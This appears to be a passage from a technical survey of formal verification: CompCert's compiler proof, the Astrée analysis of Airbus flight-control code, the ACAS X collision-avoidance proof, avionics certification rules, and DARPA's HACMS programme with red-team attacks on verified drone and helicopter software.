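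If someone has proved that every behaviour of the source program S meets a requirement, CompCert's correctness theorem implies that the compiled program C meets it too. Refinement carried over proofs of seL4's security properties in the same way. CompCert is therefore most useful to people who already verify their source code.

The theorem does not cover programs that the compiler rejects. For example, CompCert rejects a function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables when compiling for a 32-bit processor, which could not run it. But a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only use and testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

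### A compiler for sums

The first published proof about a compiler, from 1967, covered the translation of arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine. Students now do this proof as an exercise. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023), a set of lectures by one of CompCert's main developers, uses a version with numbers, variables and addition.

A stack machine keeps its intermediate results in a pile and works only at the top. This one has three instructions:

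- const n puts the number n on top.
- var x puts the current value of the variable x on top.
- add removes the top two numbers and puts their sum on top.

An expression is a number, a variable, or the sum of two smaller expressions a₁ and a₂. The compiler has one rule for each case:

- compile(n) = const n
- compile(x) = var x
- compile(a₁ + a₂) = compile(a₁), followed by compile(a₂), followed by add

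It therefore translates x + 1 into var x, const 1, add. If x = 4 and the stack is empty at the start, the program runs like this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| var x | 4 |
| const 1 | 1, 4 |
| add | 5 |

The answer is right, but this is a single test. The theorem says that for every expression a, all values of the variables and every initial stack σ, running compile(a) puts the value of a on top of σ and leaves the rest of σ unchanged. The proof is by induction on the structure of a:

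1. If a is a number n, the code is const n, which puts n on top of σ.
2. If a is a variable x, the code is var x, which puts the value of x on top of σ.
3. If a is a₁ + a₂, assume that the theorem holds for a₁ and a₂, whose values are v₁ and v₂. The code for a₁ turns σ into v₁, σ. The code for a₂ starts from that stack and turns it into v₂, v₁, σ. The add instruction then leaves v₁ + v₂, σ, and v₁ + v₂ is the value of a.

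Every expression consists of numbers and variables joined by finitely many additions, so these three cases cover all of them, however long they are.

The theorem has to cover every initial stack, even if we only want the result for an empty one. A proof for the empty stack alone fails in the third case, because v₁ is already on the stack when the code for a₂ starts. The seL4 team similarly needed invariants that no user of the kernel would ask about.

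### One proof for each pass

Programs with loops may run forever, so comparing final results is not enough. Like the seL4 proof, CompCert's proofs match single steps, in this case between the source program and the compiled one.

Blazy compiles the assignment x := x + 1 into four instructions, the three above and one that stores the top of the stack in x. Halfway through these instructions, the machine is in a state that matches no state of the source program, so it is convenient to start with a step of the source program and show that the machine can match it with one or more instructions. Compiler researchers call this forward simulation, although in the seL4 proof that name referred to matching steps of the detailed system with steps of the abstract one.

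Matching in this direction shows that C can do whatever S does, but semantic preservation requires the converse. This follows because the compiled program C is deterministic, meaning that it has only one behaviour, b, once its inputs are fixed. The source program S has some behaviour b′, and by the simulation C has b′ too. So b′ = b, and S allows the behaviour of C. The argument doesn't work for the choice between "fg" and "gf", where the source has a behaviour that the compiled program lacks. There the proof has to match steps of the compiled program with steps of the source.

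Some source steps need no machine instructions, so the proof must allow a source step to match zero instructions. Without a further condition, the prover could verify a faulty compiler that turns an endless empty loop into a program that stops at once, because every turn of the loop could match none. To prevent this, the prover assigns a natural number to each source state and shows that the number falls whenever a source step matches no instruction. A natural number can't fall forever, so if the source program runs forever, the compiled program must too.

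CompCert's proof is divided by compiler pass, because a single proof from C to machine code would be unmanageable. Leroy and colleagues describe a compiler with 20 passes, 15 of which had their own simulation proofs in 2016. One pass moves assignments and function calls out of larger expressions, others choose machine instructions or remove redundant computations, and a late one lays out each function's data in memory. The passes take the program through a series of intermediate languages, each with its own formal semantics. The theorems about the separate passes combine into one theorem about the whole chain, as the two refinement theorems did for seL4.

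CompCert, too, was designed to make proof easier. Many of its intermediate languages differ only slightly, because the developers found it easier to define a new language for each variation than to reason about subsets of a more general one. They also wrote the proved passes in Rocq's programming language, so the theorems refer directly to the functions that do the compiling. A tool then translates these functions into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, to produce a compiler that people can run. The optimisations came from textbooks of the early 1990s.

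CompCert is better evidence than seL4 for the hope of Russell and colleagues that people could verify a system component by component. A developer who adds an optimisation has to prove that the new pass preserves the meaning of its input, and can leave the other proofs alone. The proofs fit together easily because every pass has this same requirement. However, the modules of an AI agent, such as those that predict events and choose actions, would each need a different requirement, and someone would have to show that together these requirements give the behaviour people want.

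### Proved checkers for unproved producers

For some passes, an unproved algorithm produces a result, and the developers proved the correctness of a checker that accepts or rejects that result.

The allocation of registers, the few very fast storage places inside a processor, is the main example. Until this point, the compiler pretends that it has an unlimited supply of temporary variables. In that form, a function that returns x + 1 might look like this:

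1. t₁ := x
2. t₂ := 1
3. t₃ := t₁ + t₂
4. return t₃

Line 3 uses both t₁ and t₂, so they must be in different registers. Nothing reads t₁ after line 3, so t₃ can reuse its register. Putting t₁ and t₃ in register R1 and t₂ in R2 is therefore correct. If the allocator put both t₁ and t₂ in R1, then with x = 4, line 2 would overwrite the 4 with 1, and the function would return 2.

The simulation relation has to allow this sharing. After line 3, R1 contains 5, while t₁ in the original program is still 4. A relation that required every temporary variable to have the same value as its register would fail here, so CompCert's relation ignores variables whose current values can no longer affect the run.

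In a large function, finding a good allocation amounts to colouring a graph. Each temporary variable is a node, a line joins any two that need separate places, and each register is a colour. No fast method is known that always finds the best colouring, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. The rule that CompCert used in 2009 was difficult to prove correct, and the developers left it as unproved OCaml code. The proved checker then tested three conditions:

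- Variables that need separate places have different ones.
- No variable has a register that is reserved for something else while the variable is in use.
- Whole numbers are in places meant for whole numbers, and floating-point numbers in places meant for those.

If the allocation fails any of these tests, the compiler stops with an error. The theorem about the checker holds for every proposed allocation, so a bug in the unproved allocator can make CompCert reject a good program but can't make the checker accept a bad allocation. Version 2.0, released in June 2013, has a new register allocator whose results the compiler also checks.

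Blazy notes that this method saves work only if the checker is simpler than the producer, and that one checker can serve several variants of an optimisation. The compiler also runs the checker on every program, so checking must be fast. Graph colouring suits the method well, since the checker only has to look at each edge of the graph once.

The method makes no assumption about how an output is produced, so a trained neural network could replace the register allocator without weakening the theorem. It is one of the more promising ideas for AI in work on verified software. Someone must still specify what makes an output acceptable, in a form that a program can check before anyone acts on it. For register allocation, the conditions concern a finite list of variables, but a comparable checker for a robot's actions would have to predict their effects on the robot's surroundings.

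### What the proof leaves out

In early versions, a substantial amount of unproved code read and simplified the C program before the proved stages of the compiler began. The developers have since extended the proof to cover more of this work. The dates in the table come from CompCert's release history.

| Part of the compiler | Early versions | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing (inserting shared files and expanding abbreviations) | Unproved | Unproved; an external program does it |
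| Parsing (recovering the program's structure from its text) | Unproved | Proved since 2014 |
| Working out types and resolving names | Unproved | Unproved, but CompCert has had a proved type checker since 2015 |
| Expressions that change variables | Unproved code simplified them | Proved since 2010 |
| Bit fields (several small values packed into one unit of memory) | Unproved code rewrote them | Proved since 2021 |
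| Assembling and linking (turning assembly code into an executable file) | Unproved | Unproved; external programs do it |

AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, says in its factsheet *CompCert C Compiler* (2025) that the proof runs from the abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the source program, to the generated assembly code. A 2016 release added a formal account of linking so that the theorem could cover programs whose files are compiled separately, but an ordinary linker still produces the executable. For some PowerPC systems, a separate tool called Valex compares the executable with CompCert's assembly code.

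Bugs still turn up outside these limits. AbsInt's release notes for *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) list a fault in how the compiler handles C's switch statements and minor errors in calculations it does before the program runs. Both concern code that runs before the proved passes. The trusted base also includes Rocq, the OCaml compiler, and the tool that translates CompCert into OCaml.

The trusted base also includes the semantics of C. If the semantics gives no meaning to a legitimate program, the theorem treats that program as undefined and permits any output. Campbell (2012), in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, looked for such gaps in the 2011 version. He wrote an interpreter, a program that runs C code directly according to the semantics, and proved that its steps agree with CompCert's definitions. He then ran existing compiler tests on it.

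The interpreter rejected a simple program that calls a function through a pointer. CompCert compiled the program correctly, but the theorem did not cover it because the semantics contained a faulty type check. Another failure led Campbell to a bug in the proved part of the compiler. It affected the expression x ? a : b, which means "a if x is not zero, otherwise b", when a is an integer and b is a floating-point number. The semantics wrongly gave such expressions no meaning, so the proof had never required the compiler to translate them correctly.

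By luck, a later pass detected the inconsistent types and stopped with an error, so CompCert produced no bad code. With a corrected semantics, the overall theorem would still have been true, because it allows the compiler to reject any program, but the theorems about the early passes would have been false. Campbell reports that the developers fixed the bugs he found in time for their next release, and that Leroy later added a similar interpreter to CompCert. His results show that a specification needs testing even when the proof is sound. For such tests, CompCert's developers had the advantage of large collections of C programs whose correct results were known.

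### Speed and use in industry

On PowerPC and Arm processors, Leroy and colleagues found that CompCert's code ran at least twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC. It was about 10% slower than GCC's code at the lowest level of optimisation and 20% slower at the highest. On 32-bit x86 processors, which have few registers, it was about 20% slower at the lowest level. CompCert lacked advanced optimisations for loops and did worse on large matrix calculations. The PowerPC comparison used GCC 4.1.2, a version from 2007, so the gap with a 2026 compiler may be larger.

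For aircraft software, the relevant comparison for CompCert is often unoptimised code. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) reports an evaluation by Airbus engineers and CompCert's developers. They compiled a complete flight-control program, about 4 megabytes of assembly code, and obtained smaller code and better bounds on its longest possible running time. According to Blazy, most of the improvement came from using registers. The earlier method had kept every variable in memory so that inspectors could trace it from the design to the machine code. CompCert instead lets programmers mark the variables that matter, and the theorem guarantees that these marks keep their order relative to each other and to hardware accesses.

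That evaluation did not lead to CompCert's use in an aircraft. The first qualification its developers have publicised was in nuclear energy. AbsInt reports that in November 2017 the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear software, in the category for the functions most important to safety. AbsInt also names the Technical University of Munich, which uses the compiler to develop flight-control and navigation algorithms, and Airbus, which uses it for undisclosed projects.

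Early in 2026, CompCert was qualified for a new multi-function computer in the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional turboprop airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* calls this the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. This credit lets them drop, reduce or automate some of the work that the aviation standard DO-178C would otherwise require. For instance, a proof about the source code can replace some tests of the compiled code. The CompCert project describes the qualification as a huge effort, led by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. Both accounts come from interested parties, but the qualification is significant because it relied on the proof to reduce testing. It came 18 years after CompCert's first public release.

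### Why a compiler suited proof

Blazy calls compilers complicated programs with "a rather simple end-to-end specification". The specification fits into one sentence because the semantics of the source and target languages contain most of the detail. Defining those semantics was hard, as Campbell's discoveries show, but the developers could start from the C standard and the processor manuals, which describe in words what each construct should do.

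The requirement is also a relation between two texts, because the compiled program must match the behaviour of its source program. The theorem represents the outside world only through the results of input operations, and it holds for all possible results. It could therefore be proved without knowing whether a program would fly an aircraft or control a generator, and without describing the conditions in which the program would run.

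A learned agent has no source program whose meaning its weights must preserve, because training adjusts the weights to fit examples or rewards. A theorem like CompCert's could still cover the translation of a frozen network into machine code. It would guarantee that the processor computes the function the weights define, but that function could still make a car drive into a wall.

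## Avionics: proofs about flight-control and collision-avoidance software

CompCert preserves the meaning of a flight-control program, including any mistakes in it. Researchers have also proved results about aviation software itself. Two of these results fall well short of functional correctness, but they concern larger or more physical systems than seL4 and CompCert. One shows that flight-control software for Airbus airliners never makes certain errors, such as dividing by zero. The other describes when the advice of a collision-avoidance system will keep two aircraft apart.

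### Finding every value a variable can have

A run-time error is an operation that has no proper result, such as dividing by zero, writing past the end of an array, or computing a number too large to fit in its variable. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) blames the last of these, called an overflow, for the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes a tool, later known as Astrée, that looks for all such errors in C programs. Users don't have to write a specification, because the source code already shows what to check. Every divisor must be nonzero, and every array index must be within bounds.

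Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a form of static analysis that replaces the exact value of a variable with a description of all the values it might have. The simplest description is an interval. Suppose a program multiplies a sensor reading s by 40 and stores the product in a 16-bit variable, which can hold numbers up to 32,767. If s lies between −1,000 and 1,000, the product lies between −40,000 and 40,000, so the analyser raises an alarm. The programmer might respond by clamping the reading, that is, forcing it into a narrower range:

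```
if (s > 800)  s = 800;
if (s < -800) s = -800;
p = 40 * s;
```

The analyser follows both outcomes of each test and then merges them:

1. At the start, s is in [−1000, 1000].
2. The first line turns readings from 801 to 1,000 into 800 and leaves the rest alone. Afterwards s is in [−1000, 800].
3. The second line does the same at the other end, which leaves s in [−800, 800].
4. The product is therefore in [−32000, 32000] and fits into 16 bits.

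This short calculation proves that no permitted reading can cause an overflow. However, the program now treats a reading of 900 as 800. Interval analysis can't show whether an aircraft can tolerate that, because the answer depends on how the aircraft flies.

The computed intervals always contain every value that can occur, but they may contain others. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of x − 0.2x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The true result is 0.8x, which lies between 0 and 0.8. An analyser that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated subtracts [0, 0.2] from [0, 1] and gets [−0.2, 1]. If the program then took the square root of the result, the analyser would warn of a negative number that can never occur. Astrée avoids this false alarm by simplifying the expression first.

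Loops are harder. Suppose x starts at 0 and each turn of a loop replaces it with 0.5x + 100. Its values are 0, 100, 150, 175 and so on, and an analyser that followed them one by one would never finish. Astrée instead tries a series of increasingly generous bounds. If the bounds are 100 and 1,000, it goes like this:

- If x is at most 100, the next value may be as large as 150, so 100 is not a safe bound.
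- If x is at most 1,000, the next value is at most 600, so x stays below 1,000 forever.

The statement "x is between 0 and 1,000" is therefore an invariant of the loop. The tightest upper bound is 200, but 1,000 is enough to rule out an overflow.

Astrée finds invariants automatically, whereas people had to find those of seL4. In the largest program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed, the invariant of the main loop filled a 4.5-megabyte text file. It contained 9,600 intervals, about 38,000 bounds on the sum or difference of two variables, and tens of thousands of other statements. These are much shallower than seL4's invariants, because they bound the program's numbers without relating them to what the program is meant to do.

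### One family of programs

That program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. An earlier, more general version of the analyser produced 1,200 false alarms on it. Someone has to examine each alarm by hand, and Blanchet and colleagues estimated that this would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They therefore adapted the analyser to the program. They started with a program from the same family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm was false. They traced the alarms to their causes and improved the analyser until few were left. On the 132,000-line program, 11 alarms remained, and 3 in some versions. The analysis took an hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes if it reused information from an earlier run.

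This worked because the programs are all built alike. A tool generates most of their code from diagrams drawn by control engineers, and each program consists of one endless loop. It reads the sensors, computes new outputs, sends them to the hardware and waits for the next tick of a clock. Several features of this code help the analyser:

- Loops inside the main loop are short and contain few instructions.
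- The program never asks for more memory while it is running. All its variables exist from the start, so the analyser can keep a separate description of each one.
- No function calls itself. The analyser can therefore treat each call as if the function's text stood in its place, which would never end for a function that did.
- The order of all tasks is fixed in advance, so no task interrupts another halfway through a calculation.

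The clock also limits how large some numbers can grow. A counter that goes up by at most one per tick can't overflow if the flight ends before the counter reaches its limit. Interval analysis misses this, so the developers extended the tool to compare variables with the number of ticks. For one Airbus program, the engineers set a maximum of 3.6 million ticks, or ten hours at 10 milliseconds per tick.

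Digital filters, which smooth the signals from sensors, needed more mathematics. A typical filter computes its next output X′ from its last two outputs, X and Y, and a new input t:

X′ = aX − bY + t

Take a = 1.5, b = 0.64 and inputs between −1 and 1. If we know only that X and Y lie between −M and M, then X′ could be as large as 1.5M + 0.64M + 1. This is more than M, whatever M is, so no interval can be an invariant. In reality the outputs stay small, because X and Y are never both extreme with opposite signs. Blanchet and colleagues therefore added a description that relates the two:

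X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

The points (X, Y) that satisfy this condition fill an ellipse. Each step of the filter multiplies the square root of the left-hand side by √b, which is 0.8 here, and the new input adds at most 1. If the square root is at most 5 before the step, it is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 after it. The ellipse with k = 25 is therefore an invariant, so the outputs never exceed about 14.4. The real tool also allows for rounding errors. Without ellipses, it had been unable to bound the filters' outputs at all.

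The seL4 team could ask for changes to the kernel, but Blanchet and colleagues had to change their tool because they could not ask the manufacturer to change how it produced its code. In a sense, the code was still designed for proof, because engineers of critical systems had long avoided dynamic memory and complicated control flow, though for other reasons.

### From 132,000 lines to the A380

Blanchet and colleagues do not name the manufacturer, but AbsInt, which sells both Astrée and CompCert, identifies the program as the primary flight-control software of an Airbus model. The size fits the A340, since 2007 slides by Cousot, one of Astrée's designers, give 130,000 lines for the first version of that aircraft's main flight-control computer. AbsInt also claims that Astrée proved this software free of all run-time errors in 2003, but Blanchet and colleagues still reported a few alarms in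 June of that year. Either the developers removed these later or people dismissed them by hand.

The A380's fly-by-wire computer runs a million lines of code, according to Cousot's slides. That is over a hundred times as much as seL4 has. The IEEE Control Systems Society reports that Astrée analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours without a false alarm.

In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers David Delmas and Jean Souyris describe using the analyser of that name on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms, many of them from a single piece of code, used repeatedly, for which the analyser computed ranges hundreds of times too wide. Astrée's developers had to add an option to deal with it, which left 327 alarms.

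Most of the others came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries were always more than 1 apart, so the divisor could never be zero. But the analyser didn't track which two entries the program was using. It allowed each to be any entry in the table, so the difference could be zero. The engineers added an instruction to consider each position in the table separately, and 11 alarms remained.

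At least one of these alarms was genuine. The program read two hardware values, checked that each was at least 25, and then divided by their sum. Both values were volatile, so the hardware could change them between the check and the division, and the sum could be zero. A test would reveal the fault only if that change happened during the test, between those two steps. Delmas and Souyris write that an engineer who was not an expert in the method eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

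They also explain that even a handful of alarms is too many, because one neglected alarm can hide others. After an alarm, Astrée assumes that the program has stopped, since a C program may do anything after a run-time error. If a program computes 1/x twice in a row, Astrée warns only about the first division, because the program can reach the second only if x is not zero.

In the notation of the absolute-value example, ψ is the absence of run-time errors, and φ consists mainly of the ranges of all the inputs and the maximum number of ticks. The engineers supply these figures, and the analyser does not check them. If a broken sensor delivers a value outside its range, the theorem no longer applies. But writing φ requires no knowledge of aerodynamics or weather. As long as each input stays in its range, the theorem holds however the inputs change from one tick to the next, even if the change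 is physically impossible.

The results don't extend easily to other programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) states that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. It describes an attempt to extend the tool to programs whose tasks run in parallel, tested on a 1.6-million-line Airbus program that runs on a real-time operating system. According to ANR's *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency, after four years the new analyser could process the whole program but still raised many alarms. Even within the original family of programs, Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise, and then the supplier has to adapt the tool.

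*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a companion paper by Souyris and Delmas, states that freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". The analysis would pass a program that ignored the pilot and held every control surface still, or one that moved the rudder the wrong way.

### ACAS X and the motion of two aircraft

The proof about ACAS X bears more directly on whether an aircraft flies safely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed this collision-avoidance system to replace TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, advises the pilot to climb, descend or refrain from doing either. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) examined when this advice is safe.

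The requirement is unusually clear for a physical system. An imaginary flat cylinder, or "puck", surrounds the pilot's own aircraft, extending 500 feet horizontally in every direction and 100 feet up and down. A near mid-air collision occurs when the other aircraft, called the intruder, enters the puck. ψ is the condition that this never happens.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores. The designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various outcomes with certain probabilities. They gave a large penalty to near collisions and a small one to each piece of advice, since pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. A computer then calculated which action has the best expected score in each situation. Nobody wrote these rules by hand, so ACAS X resembles an AI system more than seL4, CompCert or the Airbus programs do.

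The table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, and Jeannin and colleagues considered it intractable to verify directly. Instead, they worked out the situations in which each type of advice is safe, proved their answer correct, and compared it with the table.

The proof makes these assumptions about the two aircraft:

- Both fly in a straight line at constant speed, as seen from above.
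- The intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate.
- The pilot's own aircraft can change its vertical speed at any time, but its vertical acceleration has a limit, usually half of Earth's gravitational acceleration g.
- The pilot begins to follow the advice within a fixed delay, which is five seconds for a first instruction and three for an instruction to climb or descend harder.
- She then accelerates at g/4 or more, or g/3 for the harder instructions, until she reaches the vertical speed requested.

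Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions on motion weaken the guarantee. The model also has only one intruder.

### A safe region

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height. They are 8,500 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second, so in ten seconds they will be 500 feet apart. ACAS X advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more.

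If the pilot reacts at once and does no more than the advice requires, she reaches the required climb rate after about three seconds and has climbed 211 feet after ten, so the intruder passes well below the puck. If she flies level for five seconds first, she has climbed only 86 feet when the intruder arrives, and it enters the puck. Whether the advice is safe therefore depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond.

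The general definition works the same way. Let r be the horizontal distance, r_v the speed at which it shrinks, h the height of the intruder relative to the pilot's aircraft at the start, and h_n(t) the height that the pilot must have gained after t seconds if she does the minimum. If the intruder flies level, advice to climb is safe when, for every t ≥ 0,

|r − r_v t| > 500 or h < h_n(t) − 100.

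At every moment, the intruder is either off to the side of the puck or below it. The pilot may climb faster than the advice requires, since that only takes her further from an intruder below. The guarantee does not cover an intruder above her, because she might climb into it.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), a recent paper that uses ACAS X as an example, writes the theorem in this form:

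(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

Here init fixes a few simple conditions, L means the current advice is safe, and nocol means there is no near collision. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, the system either issues new advice that passes the test L or keeps the old advice (skip). The pilot then picks an acceleration that complies with the advice, and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds. L is an invariant of this loop because advice that is safe for all future time is still safe a moment later. The theorem covers infinitely many flight paths. It leaves the speeds, delays and sizes as symbols, so engineers can change the numbers without a new proof.

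### Where the theorem and the table disagreed

The theorem applies only if every piece of advice passes the test L, and the real table did not include this test. When Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with their safe regions, they found situations where ACAS X gave advice that the theorem does not support. In those situations, a pilot could follow the advice exactly, under all the assumptions above, and still have a near collision.

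Not all of these counterexamples are faults. If two aircraft are already very close, no advice may be safe. The designers had also accepted some risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. And the first version of the theorem requires advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, while the real system can issue new advice a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second, more lenient safe region for advice that a later instruction can still correct. Comparing the system with this region also exposed behaviour that they describe as unexpected and very relevant.

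The theorem gave the developers a precise standard and a way to find where the table failed to meet it while they could still change the table. It did not show that ACAS X is safe. The comparison between the table and the safe regions doesn't depend on how the table was produced, so the same regions could serve as a standard for the neural networks that researchers later proposed to replace it.

*Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats encounters between aircraft as games. A proof about a game shows that one player can succeed whatever the other player does, which suits situations where two parties make separate choices.

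### What a certification authority accepts

DO-178 is the standard by which aviation authorities judge software on board aircraft. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, describe the version in force when they wrote, DO-178B. It divides development into a chain of steps:

1. Engineers who design the whole aircraft system pass requirements to the software team.
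2. The software team turns these into high-level requirements for the program.
3. It then derives low-level requirements, at Airbus usually for individual functions.
4. Programmers write source code that meets the low-level requirements.
5. A compiler turns the source code into the program that runs on the aircraft.

The developers must show that the result of each step is sound and agrees with the step before. Astrée contributes to the fourth step by showing that the source code has a well-defined meaning. The ACAS X proof belongs near the top of this chain because it concerns whether a rule for giving advice would keep aircraft apart. It does not cover the software that implements the rule or the sensors that supply its data. No proof connects the two ends of the chain. Souyris and colleagues wrote that industry had no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program in C meets its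 own requirements.

From 2002, Airbus engineers wrote the low-level requirements of some individual critical functions in logic and used a tool called Caveat to prove that the code satisfied them. The authorities accepted these proofs in place of tests of the same functions, on several conditions.

The developers had to qualify the prover by running it on a representative set of cases and checking that it gave the expected answers, so trust in the proof depends partly on those tests.

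Another concerns the compiler: the developers need separate evidence, such as CompCert's theorem, that compilation preserves what they proved about the source code.

The remaining condition is that the requirements cover everything a function can do. Suppose a function has a special mode that no requirement mentions. Testers measure which parts of the code their tests have run, so they would notice that the mode had never been used. But someone could prove every stated requirement without noticing the mode. Airbus had to argue, with a mixture of proof and human review, that its requirements were complete.

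DO-178C replaced DO-178B at the end of 2011 and came with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. According to Souyris and colleagues, a draft of the supplement defines what counts as a formal method and sets out when developers may use one for each objective. For the compiled program, the draft replaces the requirement to test with a broader requirement to verify, which proofs can partly satisfy. Miné and Delmas later wrote that certification authorities recognise sound static analysis as a reliable method.

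Some tests have to remain. Souyris and colleagues point out that a new aircraft often has new flight-control computers as well as new software, and that engineers also find hardware faults by running the software on these computers. They expected to keep more of these tests than the standard requires.

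## HACMS: verified foundations under unverified parts

The claim about verified substrates depends on whether a few verified programs can protect a system made mostly of unverified code. The best evidence comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the DARPA programme that Russell and colleagues cited alongside seL4. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles in three 18-month phases. A red team of professional attackers tried to break into the vehicles at the start and after each phase.

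Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who all managed HACMS for DARPA, write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the decision to fund the programme.

The researchers who worked on aircraft used a small commercial quadcopter with open-source software and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself with or without a pilot on board. According to the project's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the helicopter first flew with the new software in a July 2015 demonstration. Russell and colleagues had cited the programme six months earlier, in their January 2015 draft.

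### Proved, generated and ordinary parts

Each aircraft has two computers. The flight computer keeps the aircraft stable and moves its controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the route and runs the camera. The table shows what ran on them at the end of the programme.

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 | seL4 |
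| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, a small verified system | VxWorks, an unverified commercial system |
| Flight control | Rewritten in Ivory, a restricted programming language | Partly rewritten in Ivory |
| Checking commands from the ground | Generated from Ivory | Generated from Ivory |
| Mission computer's links to other hardware | Handwritten C | Handwritten C and existing libraries |
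| Camera software | Ordinary software on Linux | Ordinary software on Linux |

The helicopter's flight computer needed VxWorks because of its hardware. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) considered this acceptable because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

Ivory leaves out the features of C that cause many security holes. It has no null pointers or pointer arithmetic, and every array has a fixed length. A program written in Ivory therefore can't write past the end of an array, but it can still steer the helicopter the wrong way. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the helicopter by members of the project, acknowledges that Ivory alone does not give high assurance of functional correctness. Most of the new code therefore had a much weaker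 guarantee than seL4. However, Fisher and colleagues report proofs of functional correctness for two of the helicopter's functions, one that detects whether it is on the ground and one that keeps it inside a permitted area.

The researchers also proved properties of how the parts fit together. The helicopter follows a NATO standard that gives each ground station a level of authority. A station with level 3 may control the camera, and one with level 4 may also direct the flight. One component checks that a message is genuine, the next checks the sender's level, and a third acts on the command. Each component has a contract of the form "if φ, then ψ". Using a tool called AGREE, the researchers showed that these contracts together imply a contract for the whole chain, under which a navigation command reaches the third component only if the sender has level 4.

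Russell and colleagues hoped for this kind of composition, though the requirement here is far simpler than good behaviour in an AI agent. AGREE also assumes that each component meets its contract. Someone has to establish that separately, and Cofer and colleagues accept testing as one way to do it.

seL4 keeps components apart only if someone has distributed its capabilities correctly, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. A tool therefore generated the configuration from a description of the components, along with a proof that the two agree. A gap remained at start-up, because the proof about the program that sets up the configuration covered a precise model of that program and not its code. The argument from all these proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal.

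### Retrofitting the helicopter

Klein had warned that code not designed for verification takes far more work to verify. The original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and HACMS avoided the problem by leaving much of this code unverified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the conversion in steps:

1. The engineers moved the whole system, including Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This made nothing safer, because all the code could still interfere with itself.
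2. They divided the system among several virtual machines and allowed only the necessary communication between them.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
4. They analysed what an attacker in each remaining part could do to the others.

Boeing's engineers did most of this work. The camera and the data recorder stayed on Linux, partly to save effort and partly to give the red team a place to attack from.

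### Six weeks with the source code

The red team had six weeks for each of the first three assessments in this table, which follows Fisher and colleagues.

| Stage | What the attackers started with | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | Source code, documents and unrestricted access to the vehicles | Find weaknesses | Serious ones in every vehicle |
| After Phase 1 | Source code and documents | Disrupt the quadcopter by radio | Failed |
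| After Phase 2 | The same, plus full control of Linux on the mission computers | Break in by radio, or use Linux to disrupt the flight | Failed at both, but destroyed the camera software |
| After Phase 3 | Malicious software brought in by a maintenance worker or hidden in the camera | Make the helicopter leave its permitted area | Failed |

In the first assessment, the attackers took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. Cofer and colleagues report that the attackers also broke into the helicopter within an hour. By the end, according to the attackers' final report, the vehicles were "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rare even among systems in service. The attackers had found no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components.

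The last test took place in February 2017, while the helicopter flew itself around some hills in Arizona. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight. DARPA (2025) presents the test as proof of the team's confidence, because the team was willing to risk the lives of the people on board. The risk was smaller than this suggests, since a safety pilot on board could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand. Fisher says in *The Great Security Update*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the flight was mostly for demonstration and that the people in the programme already knew it would be fine.

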